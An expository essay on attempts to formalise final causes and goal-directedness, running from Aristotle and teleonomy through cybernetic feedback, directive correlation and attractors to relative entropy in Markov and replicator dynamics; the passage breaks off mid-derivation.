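# Formalising final causes: information theory, optimal control and category theory as accounts of goal-directedness

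## Final causes and six tests for a formal account

A final cause is the end for the sake of which something happens or exists. If the right explanation of an acorn's growth mentions the oak, the oak is the final cause of that growth. If someone goes walking to stay healthy, health is the final cause of the walk. Philosophers call explanation by ends *teleology*, from the Greek *telos*, "end" or "goal". Plato and Aristotle developed its classic forms in the fourth century BC, and several founders of modern science attacked it in the seventeenth century. Biologists still use it, with varying degrees of unease.

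Since the 1940s, engineers, biologists and mathematicians have tried to state the idea of a final cause precisely, with tools that range from feedback and information theory to optimal control and category theory. They want to describe a *goal-directed process*, which tends towards an end and adjusts when disturbed, with or without conscious intention. Their formalisms represent the goal by a *target*, which may be a single state, a set of states or a probability distribution. Showing that a process has a given target as its goal is much harder than writing the target down, for reasons that go back to the older idea of final causes and the disputes over it.

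### Aristotle's four causes

Aristotle wrote in *Physics* that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it, and he identified four kinds of answer to that question. For a bronze statue, the material cause is the bronze, and the formal cause is the shape that makes it a statue rather than a lump. The efficient cause is the source of the change. Strictly, this is the art of bronze-casting rather than the artisan who has mastered it, which lets Aristotle explain the statue without appealing to the artisan's beliefs or desires. The final cause is what the work is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* illustrates this with the steps of casting. The artisan makes a model, prepares a mould, melts the bronze and pours it, and each step makes sense only in view of the finished statue.

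Aristotle did not make deliberation a requirement for final causes, because he wanted the same pattern of explanation to cover spiders' webs, swallows' nests and roots that grow downwards for nourishment, which involve no planning. He wrote that "art does not deliberate", and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would grow naturally.

Aristotle also answered an objection that sounds surprisingly modern. Rain falls because vapour cools, and the corn grows as a result, but the rain does not fall in order to make it grow. In the same way, the objection runs, sharp front teeth and broad molars may have arisen by necessity, and the animals whose parts happened to fit together survived while the rest perished. Aristotle replied that teeth come up this way always or for the most part, and coincidences do not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument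 offers final causes as the best explanation of a regularity rather than proving them. It would therefore fail if someone found a better explanation.

### Why physics dropped ends and biology kept them

Francis Bacon held in *The New Organon* (1620) that the final cause "rather corrupts than advances the sciences", except those that deal with human action. He thought that ends relate to the nature of man, not to the nature of the universe. Baruch Spinoza similarly argued that people act for ends themselves and so judge everything else by their own case. When a stone falls from a roof and kills a man, they ask why the wind blew just then and why he was passing, until they arrive at the will of God. Aristotle had used nearly the same example, and he too denied that the stone fell for the purpose of striking the man. Spinoza also complained that the doctrine turns nature upside down by treating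 effects as causes. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) connects this complaint with the charge now known as backward causation, that an unrealised future state would have to influence the present.

Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, call the defeat of teleology in the Scientific Revolution a myth that Robert Boyle and René Descartes helped to spread. Boyle wanted to eliminate Aristotle's ends within nature, yet he believed that God had chosen the laws of motion to suit God's own ends. Anatomists went on asking what organs were for. Charles Darwin then explained the fit between organisms and their surroundings without a designer, which gave a rival account of the regularity on which Aristotle had relied. But natural selection also made "what is it good for?" a respectable working question. When the botanist Asa Gray wrote in 1874 that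 Darwin had brought natural science back to teleology, Darwin replied that the remark especially pleased him.

Unease about teleological notions persisted. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr had four objections, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996). These notions seem to bring in a special life force, require backward causation, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to things that have none. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh noted that his colleagues were willing to say that a turtle came ashore and laid its eggs, but were reluctant to say that it came ashore to lay them. He thought this scruple needless, and proposed the word *teleonomic* for all end-directed systems to make clear that describing a system this way does not commit anyone to Aristotle's metaphysics.

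Pittendrigh's term "teleonomy" was popular in the 1960s and 1970s. Dresow and Love judge that it has little to offer research now, and Deacon and García-Valdecasas argue more harshly that it lets biologists avoid the problem of teleology without solving it. That criticism seems right, because the term sets the respectable cases apart without identifying what they have in common, which a formal definition would have to do.

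### An end that lies in the future and may never come

A mouse runs down a corridor because of the cheese it is going to eat. But causes come before their effects, and the mouse eats only after it runs, so the eating cannot cause the running.

Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology*, thinks this objection rests on a misunderstanding. A knife can have the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts anything with it, and in that case there is no future cutting to act as a cause. Likewise, if a cat catches the mouse halfway to the cheese, the mouse was still running for the sake of the cheese. A statement about an end must therefore be, at least in part, a statement about how things are now. This reply avoids backward causation but, as Tugby admits, it requires something in the mouse's present condition or past to determine which possible outcome is the goal, even though that outcome may never occur.

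Aristotle's answer was that the adult at the end of development has the same form as the parent who began it. As he often said, it takes a human being to generate a human being. Likewise, the form that explains the acorn's growth already exists in the parent oak, so the future tree doesn't have to cause anything. Few scientists still believe in such forms, and much later work looks for a substitute. Mayr proposed a program, a set of instructions written chiefly in DNA, which exists before the process starts and encodes its goal. The philosopher Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, regards this as a metaphor at best, because the activity of genes depends so heavily on the conditions around them.

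### Goals, functions and purposes

People often use these three words interchangeably. A *goal* belongs to a process or an activity, or to the system that carries it out. A *function* can belong to something that does not move. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. A thermostat as a whole has the goal of holding a temperature, while the bimetallic strip inside it has the function of measuring the temperature.

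The goal of a single behaviour can differ from its function. Freshwater plankton rise and sink in the water every day. The philosopher Larry Wright took their goal to be constant light, which can be tested with lamps, and the function of the movement to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but agrees that the goal and function differ. The plankton respond to light, but on the common view that a function is the effect for which natural selection favoured a trait, the function of their movement involves something merely correlated with light.

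A *conscious purpose* is narrower than either, because it requires an agent that mentally represents a goal and acts in order to attain it. Mayr accepted that many birds and mammals have such purposes. A tadpole turning into a frog has no such purpose, though most writers on the subject count its development as goal-directed.

Ends also differ in whether they belong to the thing itself or to someone else. A hammer is for driving nails because people make it and use it for that. Aristotle made the same point about beds and coats, which have no inner impulse to change except through the material they consist of. He cited the sophist Antiphon, who said that if someone planted a bed and anything came up, it would be wood. An animal or a plant has its source of growth inside it. Plato, by contrast, treated the whole world as an artefact, with order imposed from outside by a divine craftsman. A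 thermostat falls somewhere between a hammer and a plant, since it makes its own adjustments but someone else sets the target temperature.

### Six tests

*Direction.* The end must explain what happens now, and every cause must still come before its effect. A full account of the mouse's nerves and muscles easily avoids backward causation, but the cheese no longer figures in it as an end. To meet both requirements, most theorists put something that stands for the end at the start of the process: an intention, Mayr's program or, in the version Okasha finds most promising, an inner representation of the goal state, which need not be conscious. He concedes that this version suits animal behaviour better than embryos, because the claim that a genome represents the adult body is much more controversial.

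*Compensation.* After a disturbance, the process should reach the same end by a different route. The philosopher Ernest Nagel distinguished plasticity, the ability to reach the goal along several paths and from several starting points, from persistence, the ability to stay on course through internal adjustments. His example was the water content of human blood, which the body holds at about 90 per cent.

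The test of *discrimination* requires an account to separate purposive systems from things like a marble in a bowl, which also ends up at the bottom wherever it is released and returns there if nudged. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs with a pendulum returning to rest. Nagel tried to exclude such cases by adding a condition, "orthogonality", which was meant to rule out the plain results of physical law, but Okasha finds it somewhat obscure. Deacon and García-Valdecasas instead distinguish terminal processes from target-directed ones. A terminal process runs to a maximum or minimum determined by outside conditions, as when sugar spreads evenly through tea or frozen food warms to the temperature of the kitchen. A target-directed process stops at a value that depends on the system's own organisation, and reaching it takes work. This distinction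 cannot be reduced to a rule that purposive systems oppose the natural direction of change, because someone who stirs tea is speeding up mixing that would have happened anyway.

*Failure.* A system can miss its goal, and the goal may not even exist. Okasha's example is a salmon swimming home to a stream that has dried up. A definition that equates the goal with whatever state the process ends in cannot describe this fish. The possibility of failure does not require a gap in the laws of physics. Babcock and McShea (2022), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, argue that their account of goal-directed things is compatible with determinism.

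*Source.* An observer can pair any process with any target, so the account has to show where the goal comes from and why it is that goal rather than another. Behaviour alone seldom identifies the goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, any food, or the warm corner where the cheese is.

*Error.* A formal account must distinguish going wrong from merely doing something else. Barandiaran and Rama remark in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness* that it seems proper to say that a trait is not working or that behaviour is faulty, whereas nobody describes a planet as mistaken. Error is easy to confuse with failure, but either can occur without the other. A sound acorn fails if a squirrel eats it, and a jammed thermostat is faulty even if mild weather keeps the room at the right temperature. Aristotle allowed for both, saying that natural processes reach their end "if there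 is no impediment" and that nature can make mistakes, as a doctor does who pours out the wrong dose.

Some philosophers reject one of these tests outright. Robert Cummins and Paul Davies see no need for a theory of function to allow for error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cummins's account implies that a heart with a hole in it that cannot circulate enough blood lacks that function. More philosophers reject the source test. Immanuel Kant held that the purposiveness people see in organisms is a product of their own limited faculties. Okasha takes seriously a related modern view, on which thermoregulation, migration and the growth of a tadpole have nothing in common except that they all remind human observers of somebody pursuing an aim. Daniel Dennett sees no sharp line between having beliefs and goals and behaving as if one had them. For him, what matters is whether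 treating a system as if it had them is a useful way to predict it, a strategy he calls the intentional stance. These positions are reasoned, so a formal account built on one of them deserves a different verdict from one that is presented as giving an objective goal but leaves the modeller to choose it.

### A ball, a thermostat, a mouse and an acorn

Four systems are enough to try a proposal on.

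| System | What it does | Where a goal would come from | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Rolls down the side and comes to rest at the bottom | Gravity and the shape of the bowl fix the resting point; most people see no goal | A ridge can stop it halfway, but nothing has gone wrong |
| Thermostat | Switches a heater on and off to hold a room at 20 °C | The person who sets the dial | Someone leaves a window open (failure); the strip jams (error) |
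| Mouse seeking cheese | Runs through a maze, and tries another way when a door is shut | Hunger, with learning and evolution behind it | The cheese is gone (failure); the mouse turns into an alley it knows to be blind (error) |
| Acorn | Grows into an oak if conditions allow | Disputed: an inherited form, a genetic program, natural selection, the seedling's upkeep of itself | A squirrel eats it (failure); the seedling grows deformed (error) |

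The ball is the control, because a definition that gives it a goal probably gives one to everything. A few philosophers would accept that result. Tugby, for example, thinks that even the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system. The thermostat easily passes the compensation test but is a difficult case for the source test. It is hard to say what the mouse wants without simply inferring it from where the mouse went.

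The acorn poses a different problem, because most acorns never become oaks. Aristotle's argument from what happens "always or for the most part" therefore depends on his proviso that nothing impedes the process. A definition that takes the most common outcome as the goal would wrongly make feeding squirrels the acorn's goal.

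## Feedback and compensation in the cybernetic definition of purpose

One of the earliest of these formal proposals grew out of air defence. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a predictor for anti-aircraft guns that would calculate from tracking data where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived. They and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth wrote a seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which Pickering traces to that work in *The Birth of Cybernetics*. The essay proposed a definition of purpose that applies equally to a torpedo and a cat, and it became central to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

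### Purpose as behaviour under feedback control

Rosenblueth and colleagues looked at how an object's output relates to its input and ignored its internal organisation. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour. Behaviour is *active* if the object supplies the energy, which excludes a thrown stone and a soaring bird. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and random otherwise. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if negative feedback guides it. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever attracts it.

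In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the object does next, in a way that narrows the gap. (In positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, the returning signal adds to the input.) A torpedo that homes in on its target meets the definition. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock does not meet the definition because its hands are not moving toward any final position.

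Fast movements are a problem for this scheme. A frog strikes at a fly too quickly to correct its aim by sight mid-strike, so Rosenblueth and colleagues classed such strikes as purposeful without feedback. But they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must arrive at some time. Both statements can be true only if seeing the fly before the strike counts as feedback, which is a much broader sense of the term than engineers use. Okasha reports that Ernst Mayr thought feedback often makes a goal-directed process more precise but does not make it goal-directed.

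Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not offer their definition as a theory of final causes. They held that purposefulness was independent of any kind of causality, and thought teleology had been discredited because people defined it as a cause that comes after its effect. Even so, their definition suggests how an end could govern a process without acting from the future. This is easiest to see in a thermostat.

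### A thermostat in one equation

Imagine an idealised thermostat that can cool as well as heat, and that works harder the further the room is from the setting on the dial. Let x be the room's temperature, g the setting, and d the effect of draughts, sunshine and anything else that disturbs the room. Then

dx/dt = −k(x − g) + d

where dx/dt is the rate at which the temperature changes, and k is a positive number that measures how strongly the device responds. If x is above g, the first term is negative and the room cools. If x is below g, the room warms. Without disturbance the gap shrinks exponentially: after a time t it is e^(−kt) times its original size. With g at 20 °C and k at 2 per hour, a room that starts at 14 °C reaches about 19.2 °C in an hour, and one that starts at 26 °C comes down to about 20.8 °C.

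Every term on the right-hand side takes its present value. The goal is g, the current position of a dial, and the room's future temperature does not appear. If someone turns the dial down to 17 °C at noon, the room's temperature follows a different course from noon onwards, before it has ever reached 17 °C.

The equation also covers systems that fail to reach their goal. Suppose an open window would cool the room by 3 degrees an hour, so that d = −3. The temperature settles where the two terms cancel, at g + d/k, or 18.5 °C. The goal is still 20 °C, because g is still 20. An engineer can remove the shortfall by adding a term that grows for as long as the gap lasts. Optimal control theory derives whole feedback rules of this kind by minimising a cost function.

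Delay can disrupt the device more than a draught can. If the device responds to an earlier temperature instead of the current one, the temperature swings grow once k times the delay exceeds π/2, which for k = 2 means a delay of about 47 minutes. Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, corrects too hard and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compared it with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, their hand shakes more and more until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues found the likeness so vivid that they suggested the cerebellum's main function was to control feedback in purposeful movement.

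Engineers call x − g the "error", but this quantity has little to do with the test of error. A working thermostat can have a gap of six degrees on a cold morning, and a jammed one may have no gap. *Mistakes in action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) gives mistakes a central place in its account of goal-directedness.

### Directive correlation

The biologist E. S. Russell stressed in *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* (1945) that organisms reach the same goal in different ways and from different starting points. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) retells an example from Gerd Sommerhoff, who published a theory of such behaviour in 1950. If a rat has learned its way through a maze to a food box and an experimenter then floods the maze, the rat will swim to the box. It has never practised swimming there, so a list of learned muscular responses cannot explain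 its behaviour.

Sommerhoff called the underlying pattern *directive correlation*. He wanted an objective property that an observer could find in a system without assuming conscious purposes or hidden mental states. *A Sharper Image* (Stern, 2020) quotes his conditions for directive correlation, which the thermostat can illustrate.

Sommerhoff used the term coenetic variable for something that varies beforehand and affects both the surroundings and the action, such as the outdoor temperature. Conant and Ashby identify it with the "primary disturbers" that a regulator must deal with. The outdoor temperature affects e, the rate at which the house loses heat. If the house loses 0.2 kilowatts for every degree of difference between inside and outside, keeping it at 20 °C takes 2 kilowatts of heating when it is 10 °C outdoors and 4 kilowatts when it is 0 °C. Through the thermostat, the outdoor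 temperature also affects a, the heater's output.

The room will stay at 20 °C only if the heater's output, a, matches the rate at which the room loses heat, e. Sommerhoff wrote this kind of requirement as f(a, e) = 0, and here f is a − e. Directive correlation exists when a and e satisfy the equation across a range of outdoor temperatures. A heater stuck at 2 kilowatts also keeps the room at 20 °C when it is 10 °C outside, but only by luck, and the room will get colder when the outdoor temperature drops.

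Sommerhoff added that a and e must be "orthogonal", meaning that the system's laws must not by themselves force the two to match, so mismatched pairs must be possible starting states. He also expected the result to be very improbable in advance.

Under this definition, the frog's strike is no longer a problem. The fly's position a moment ago affects both where the fly is now and where the tongue goes, and the two match over a range of positions, whether or not the strike is corrected on the way. The improbability condition works less well. Stern points out that if a and e vary continuously, the pairs that satisfy an exact equation have zero probability. But light obeys the law of refraction, which is also an exact equation. This kind of improbability therefore cannot distinguish a rat from a ray of light, so the definition relies mainly on orthogonality to do that.

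### Attractors and external fields

A more abstract approach describes a system's goal by where its dynamics lead. An *attractor* is a region of possible states that a system can enter but not leave. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) starts from perturbations, which disturb a system, and actions, which respond to them. The goal is whatever stable pattern the actions follow despite the perturbations. It might be a final state or a region within which the system keeps changing.

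They use networks of chemical reactions to show how such patterns can arise. Suppose that substance A turns into B, B into C, and C back into B. Nothing produces A, so A runs out whatever the starting mixture, while B and C keep turning into each other. No part of this network senses anything or stores a target value. Predators and prey likewise regulate each other's numbers by negative feedback, although nobody has set a number for them to reach.

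Since attractors are common, the account needs to exclude the ball in the bowl. Busseniers and colleagues require the end state to be far from equilibrium, so that the system must keep using energy to reach and hold it. They also contrast a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind. The energy requirement excludes the ball but not a candle flame, which also needs a continuous supply of energy and recovers its shape after a draught. They further require that the system choose its direction or appear to, which makes the definition depend on the observer's judgement again.

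Failure is a harder test for this approach. Busseniers and colleagues adopt the cybernetician Stafford Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. A mouse that runs into a live trap baited with cheese enters a region it cannot leave, and a hundred mice released from different starting points might all do the same, though none of them was trying to get caught. Anyone who infers goals from attractors therefore needs a further reason to call the cheese the goal and the trap an accident.

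In Babcock and McShea's field theory, a goal-directed thing sits inside a larger external structure, a *field*, that directs it from wherever it is. This would explain both of Nagel's marks of goal-directedness, persistence and plasticity. A mouse following the smell of cheese fits this description well, because the smell fills the corridor while the mouse is moving and can bring it back after a wrong turn.

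The field need not determine every movement. Babcock and McShea compare it to a helium balloon drifting about a room. The balloon determines where the helium atoms are on average, but each atom can be anywhere inside it. This kind of nesting also allows part of an organism to be inside a field that belongs to the whole organism, so "external" means external to the thing being directed. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) use the same theory to derive a view of agency centred on hierarchy and control.

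Gravity is a field, though, and the bowl surrounds the ball. Babcock and McShea intend their theory to cover purely physical systems, so they have little reason to exclude the ball. Counting it as goal-directed is consistent with that aim, but it gives up the requirement that a definition distinguish goal-directed systems from others.

### The compass needle and the ball

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought that the 1943 definition covered far too much. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that a still object would exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it moved. He also complained that the 1943 paper never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things stand in some mutual relation. In that sense, a car that runs out of petrol reaches a final condition correlated with the nearest tree. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in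 *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor seemed to object emphatically to almost everything in their paper.

One of Taylor's examples was a compass needle, which returns to north whenever someone pushes it away. Rosenblueth and Wiener classed its motion as passive, and in their scheme only active behaviour could be purposeful. Yet they conceded that it seemed desirable to regard the needle as purposeful, with its resting position as the goal. After that concession, they could no longer use the distinction between active and passive behaviour to exclude the ball.

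William Powers, who wanted "a quantitative science of purposive systems", proposed solving this problem by moving the goal inside the mechanism. In his model, a control system compares a sensory signal with an internal *reference signal* and acts to reduce the difference. *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* (2007) describes the same arrangement, in which a comparator measures the difference between the system's state and its goal, and activates the controller until the outcome falls within a range of tolerance.

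Von Glasersfeld uses this model to answer Taylor. The magnetic field alone determines where the needle comes to rest, just as the wind determines the direction of a weathervane. But in a thermostat, the same input can have opposite effects. A reading of 18 °C turns the heating up if the dial is at 20 °C and down if it is at 16 °C. Taylor had described feedback as the effects of behaviour acting back on the object. This description leaves out the reference. The reply is good, but it abandons the method of Rosenblueth and colleagues, who deliberately ignored internal organisation. It also puts von Glasersfeld at odds with Babcock and McShea, since his reply disqualifies the needle for being guided by an outside field.

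The ball shows why someone has to examine a system's internal mechanism. If the ball is in a shallow round bowl full of syrup, so that friction dominates its momentum, its distance from the centre obeys the thermostat's equation, with g as the lowest point of the bowl, k as the steepness of the sides divided by the friction, and d as any pushes the ball receives. Someone who saw only x over time could not tell which system had produced the record, however many disturbances they tried.

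The thermostat and the ball in a bowl do have different mechanisms. An electrician can cut the wire between the thermostat's sensor and its heater and leave both working, after which the heating no longer has to match the temperature. Nobody can disconnect the force on the ball from its position in the same way. Sommerhoff's orthogonality was probably meant to capture this difference, but the difference depends on what counts as fixed. With the wiring fixed, temperature determines heating as strictly as position determines force, and if the bowl can be bent, the force on the ball can vary at the same position.

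The difference is easier to state in terms of a reference signal, if the system really has one. Ward (2026) argues that an inner state represents a goal only if it makes a specific causal contribution to the outcome and can be separated from any particular behaviour of the system. The rat in the flooded maze is a plausible case, because whatever directs it to the food can work through either running or swimming. A dial that can only switch one heater is a more doubtful case. Ward concludes that people should attribute such representations much more sparingly.

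### The empty mousehole

Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote of signals *from the goal*, but no signals can come from a goal that does not exist. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem with the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole. If the mouse has gone, the cat is still waiting to catch one, but no mouse is there to guide it. Okasha raises the same problem with a salmon swimming home to a dried-up stream, and he thinks it defeats any attempt to define goal-directedness by feedback alone.

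Sommerhoff's definition can do a little better by appealing to what would happen across a range of cases. For example, if a mouse came out on the left, the cat would pounce to the left. A field can also outlast its source, as when the smell of a mouse lingers at the hole. But a cat may wait because it remembers seeing a mouse there yesterday, and then only something inside the cat can direct it now.

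An internal reference deals with this case because the reference exists whether or not the mouse does. Von Glasersfeld stresses that Powers's goal is neither outside the mechanism nor in the future. But a thermostat that reads two degrees too high will keep its reading at 20 °C while the room stays at 18 °C, and its comparator will register no error. Powers accepted that control systems control their perceptions, and called one of his books *Behavior: The Control of Perception*. If the cat's goal is likewise a certain kind of perception, a sufficiently good toy mouse would achieve it. Most people would say that the toy had fooled the cat, but this requires the cat's goal to involve actual mice as well as a reference signal.

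### Several goals for one behaviour

It can be unclear whether a mouse wants cheese, any food or a warm corner. The same is true even of a thermostat, which regulates the room's temperature, the bend in its metal strip and its owner's comfort. Because these normally vary together, the thermostat's behaviour doesn't show which one is its goal. Okasha regards this ambiguity as the basic weakness of every behavioural definition of purpose.

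Experiments can separate some of the candidates. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson trains a rat to press a lever for a reward, then uses conditioning to make that reward less attractive. If the rat presses the lever as before, he counts the action as a habit. If it presses less, the outcome passes one of his two tests for being a goal. The other requires the rat to be sensitive to whether the action produces the outcome, so that it can learn when a different action starts to bring the reward instead. Okasha thinks this test is too strict, since an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without such causal knowledge.

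Finding a reference signal would further narrow the candidates for a system's goal. In a thermostat, it shows that the device is not regulating the heating bill. But it does not show which link in the chain from the air to the strip is being regulated, because under normal conditions the same setting fits them all. An observer also cannot infer a stored goal from clever compensation. *Portia* spiders make long detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and appear to have planned the route. According to experiments that Okasha describes, they follow a simple rule that depends on whether horizontal lines are in view.

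People present the opposite problem, because they often drop a goal at the first setback or replace it with another, and so may show little persistence even when they plainly had a purpose. A reference signal can accommodate this because it can change. Busseniers and colleagues mention mechanisms that adjust the reference value of a feedback loop, and von Glasersfeld describes a prisoner who works through a series of intermediate goals, each with its own reference, to escape.

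The remaining test concerns the source of the reference. One loop may set the reference for another, but the series has to start somewhere. A person sets a thermostat's dial, and the prisoner constructs a picture of life outside from past experience. For simpler organisms, *Top-Down Causation by Information Control* treats the goal as built into the controller. It adds that holding a state at its goal value is generally a means of supporting other processes that the whole system needs, rather than an end in itself.

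## Falling relative entropy to a target distribution

The feedback definitions usually give a system one preferred value of one quantity, such as a room temperature of 20 °C. Many processes have a spread of outcomes even when they succeed. A developing tissue, for example, needs several kinds of cell in certain proportions. The target for such a process can be a probability distribution q, which gives the probability each possible state would have at the goal. If the process tends towards q, then p_t, the distribution of states at time t, should become more like q over time. Relative entropy measures the remaining difference, and a theorem in information theory gives conditions under which this difference cannot grow. But so many processes meet those conditions that the theorem cannot distinguish the goal-directed ones.

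### A molecule in two chambers

The measure is the relative entropy of p to q:

D(p||q) = Σ p_i ln(p_i/q_i)

where the sum runs over all possible states i. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are the same. It can also be read as the information someone gains by changing their estimate from q to p. A person who thinks a coin is fair and then learns that it landed heads gains ln 2, or one bit. A person who was already sure of heads gains nothing. Relative entropy is not a true distance, because D(p||q) and D(q||p) generally differ.

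A box has two chambers, one nine times as large as the other, with a small hole between them. In the long run, a gas molecule wandering about the box will spend 90 per cent of its time in the large chamber, so q = (0.9, 0.1). Suppose the molecule is equally likely to start in either chamber, and the hole is sized so that the gap between p and q halves every hour.

| Hours | Chance of large chamber | Chance of small chamber | Entropy of p | Relative entropy to q |
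|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 | 0.154 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.423 | 0.012 |
| Long run | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0 |

Ordinary entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, also happens to fall here. But if the molecule had started in the large chamber with probability 1, its entropy would have risen from 0 to 0.325, while the relative entropy would still have fallen, from 0.105 to 0. Relative entropy is therefore the better guide to where a process is heading.

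The same table could describe a dish of cells switching between type A and type B at rates that eventually leave nine in ten as type A. If the dish starts half and half, it passes through exactly these numbers. Many biologists would be willing to say that the cells were developing towards their proper proportions, though hardly anyone would say this of the gas.

### Why the measure cannot rise

Both examples are Markov processes, in which the chance of the next move depends only on the present state. A distribution is *stationary* if the process leaves it unchanged. Baez and Pollard (2016), in *Relative entropy in biological systems*, prove that D(p_t||q) never rises in a Markov process if q is stationary. Let H_ij be the rate at which the process moves from state j to state i, and let r_i = p_i/q_i, which is above 1 when state i is more probable now than it will be under q. Differentiating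 D and rearranging gives

dD/dt = Σ H_ij p_j [ln(r_i/r_j) + 1 − r_i/r_j]

where the sum runs over all pairs of different states. The rates and the probabilities cannot be negative. The bracket cannot be positive, because ln s is at most s − 1 for every positive number s. So no term in the sum can be above zero, and D can only fall or stay level.

In physics, this is a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Baez and Pollard show that D(p||q), multiplied by the temperature, is the difference in free energy between p and q, where free energy is roughly the energy available for useful work. *Relative Entropy* reaches a similar interpretation from two physical examples.

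The proof also works for two distributions that are both changing. If two boxes like the one above have different odds on where the molecule starts, the relative entropy between their distributions also falls, although neither is a target for the other. The theorem describes a process gradually losing information about its starting point. A stationary target is the special case in which one of the two distributions does not change.

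### Natural selection as learning

In biology, a similar result has encouraged a more ambitious reading. The replicator equation is a simple model of natural selection in which p_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i, and f_i is that type's fitness, meaning its growth rate per head. Fitness may depend on P, the numbers of all the types. The equation is

dp_i/dt = (f_i − f̄) p_i

where f̄ is the average fitness of the population. Types with above-average fitness gain share and the others lose it.

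Now fix a target mixture q and ask how D(q||p), with q in front this time, changes as p evolves. Only p_i varies in Σ q_i ln(q_i/p_i), so

dD/dt = −Σ q_i (dp_i/dt)/p_i = −Σ q_i (f_i − f̄) = f̄ − Σ q_i f_i

Since f̄ is Σ p_i f_i, the result is

dD(q||p)/dt = f(P)·(p − q)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers term by term and adding up. The right-hand side compares the average fitness of the present population with the average fitness that a few newcomers in the proportions q would have if they joined it. As long as the newcomers would do better, the population is getting closer to q.

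The biologist John Maynard Smith called a population's composition an *evolutionarily stable state* if selection restores it after any small enough disturbance. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (Harper, 2009) adopts a version in which q is such a state if newcomers in the proportions q would have higher average fitness than every population whose mixture is close to q. This is equivalent to f(P)·(p − q) being negative for those populations. Harper therefore proves that a mixture q containing every type is evolutionarily stable if and only if D(q||p) falls throughout some neighbourhood of q.

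D never rises, whatever the starting mixture, only if newcomers in the proportions q do at least as well as the residents of every possible population, including those far from q. Baez and Pollard call this condition dominance. Meeting it only near q may not be enough, as a coordination game shows. Suppose that individuals of two types, A and B, score 1 when they meet their own type and 0 otherwise. An all-A population and an all-B population are both evolutionarily stable. But if 40 per cent start as A, selection eliminates them, and the relative entropy of the all-A target grows from 0.92 without limit.

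Baez (2012), in *Information Geometry (Part 11)*, interprets D(q||p) as the amount the population has "left to learn" about its environment and itself. Harper gives the idea a firmer basis by matching selection to Bayes's rule for revising beliefs. If two equally common types leave three offspring and one respectively, their shares in the next generation are 3/4 and 1/4. Someone who thinks two hypotheses equally likely, and then sees evidence three times as probable under the first, should also assign them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. A type's shares before and after selection correspond to a hypothesis's probabilities before and after the evidence, and its fitness corresponds to how well the hypothesis predicted that evidence. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) credits this view of the equation to the statistician Cosma Shalizi.

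The match is exact, but calling it "learning" overstates what it shows. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) points out that the replicator equation describes any proportional growth in which the shares must add up to one. Money left in savings accounts at different interest rates, for example, obeys it. The account with the highest rate eventually holds almost all the money, and D(q||p) falls towards zero, although nothing has been learned. The analogy also requires an infinite population without mutation, so a type that is absent stays absent.

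The population need not benefit from what it "learns", either. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that defectors take over from any starting mixture that includes them, so the all-defector population is the target. If 99 per cent of the population cooperate at first, the average payoff drops from 1.98 to 0 while D(q||p) falls steadily from 4.6 to 0.

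### Cycles, and the order of p and q

Some populations never settle. Among three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* that Traulsen and Hauert describe, a toxin-producing strain eliminates a neutral one, an immune strain that makes no toxin outgrows the producer, and the neutral strain outgrows the immune one. This is a game of rock, paper, scissors. Let a win pay 1, a draw 0 and a loss −s, and let q be the equal mixture. If x, y and z are the three shares, Baez and Pollard's formula becomes

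dD(q||p)/dt = −(1 − s)(1/3 − xy − yz − zx)

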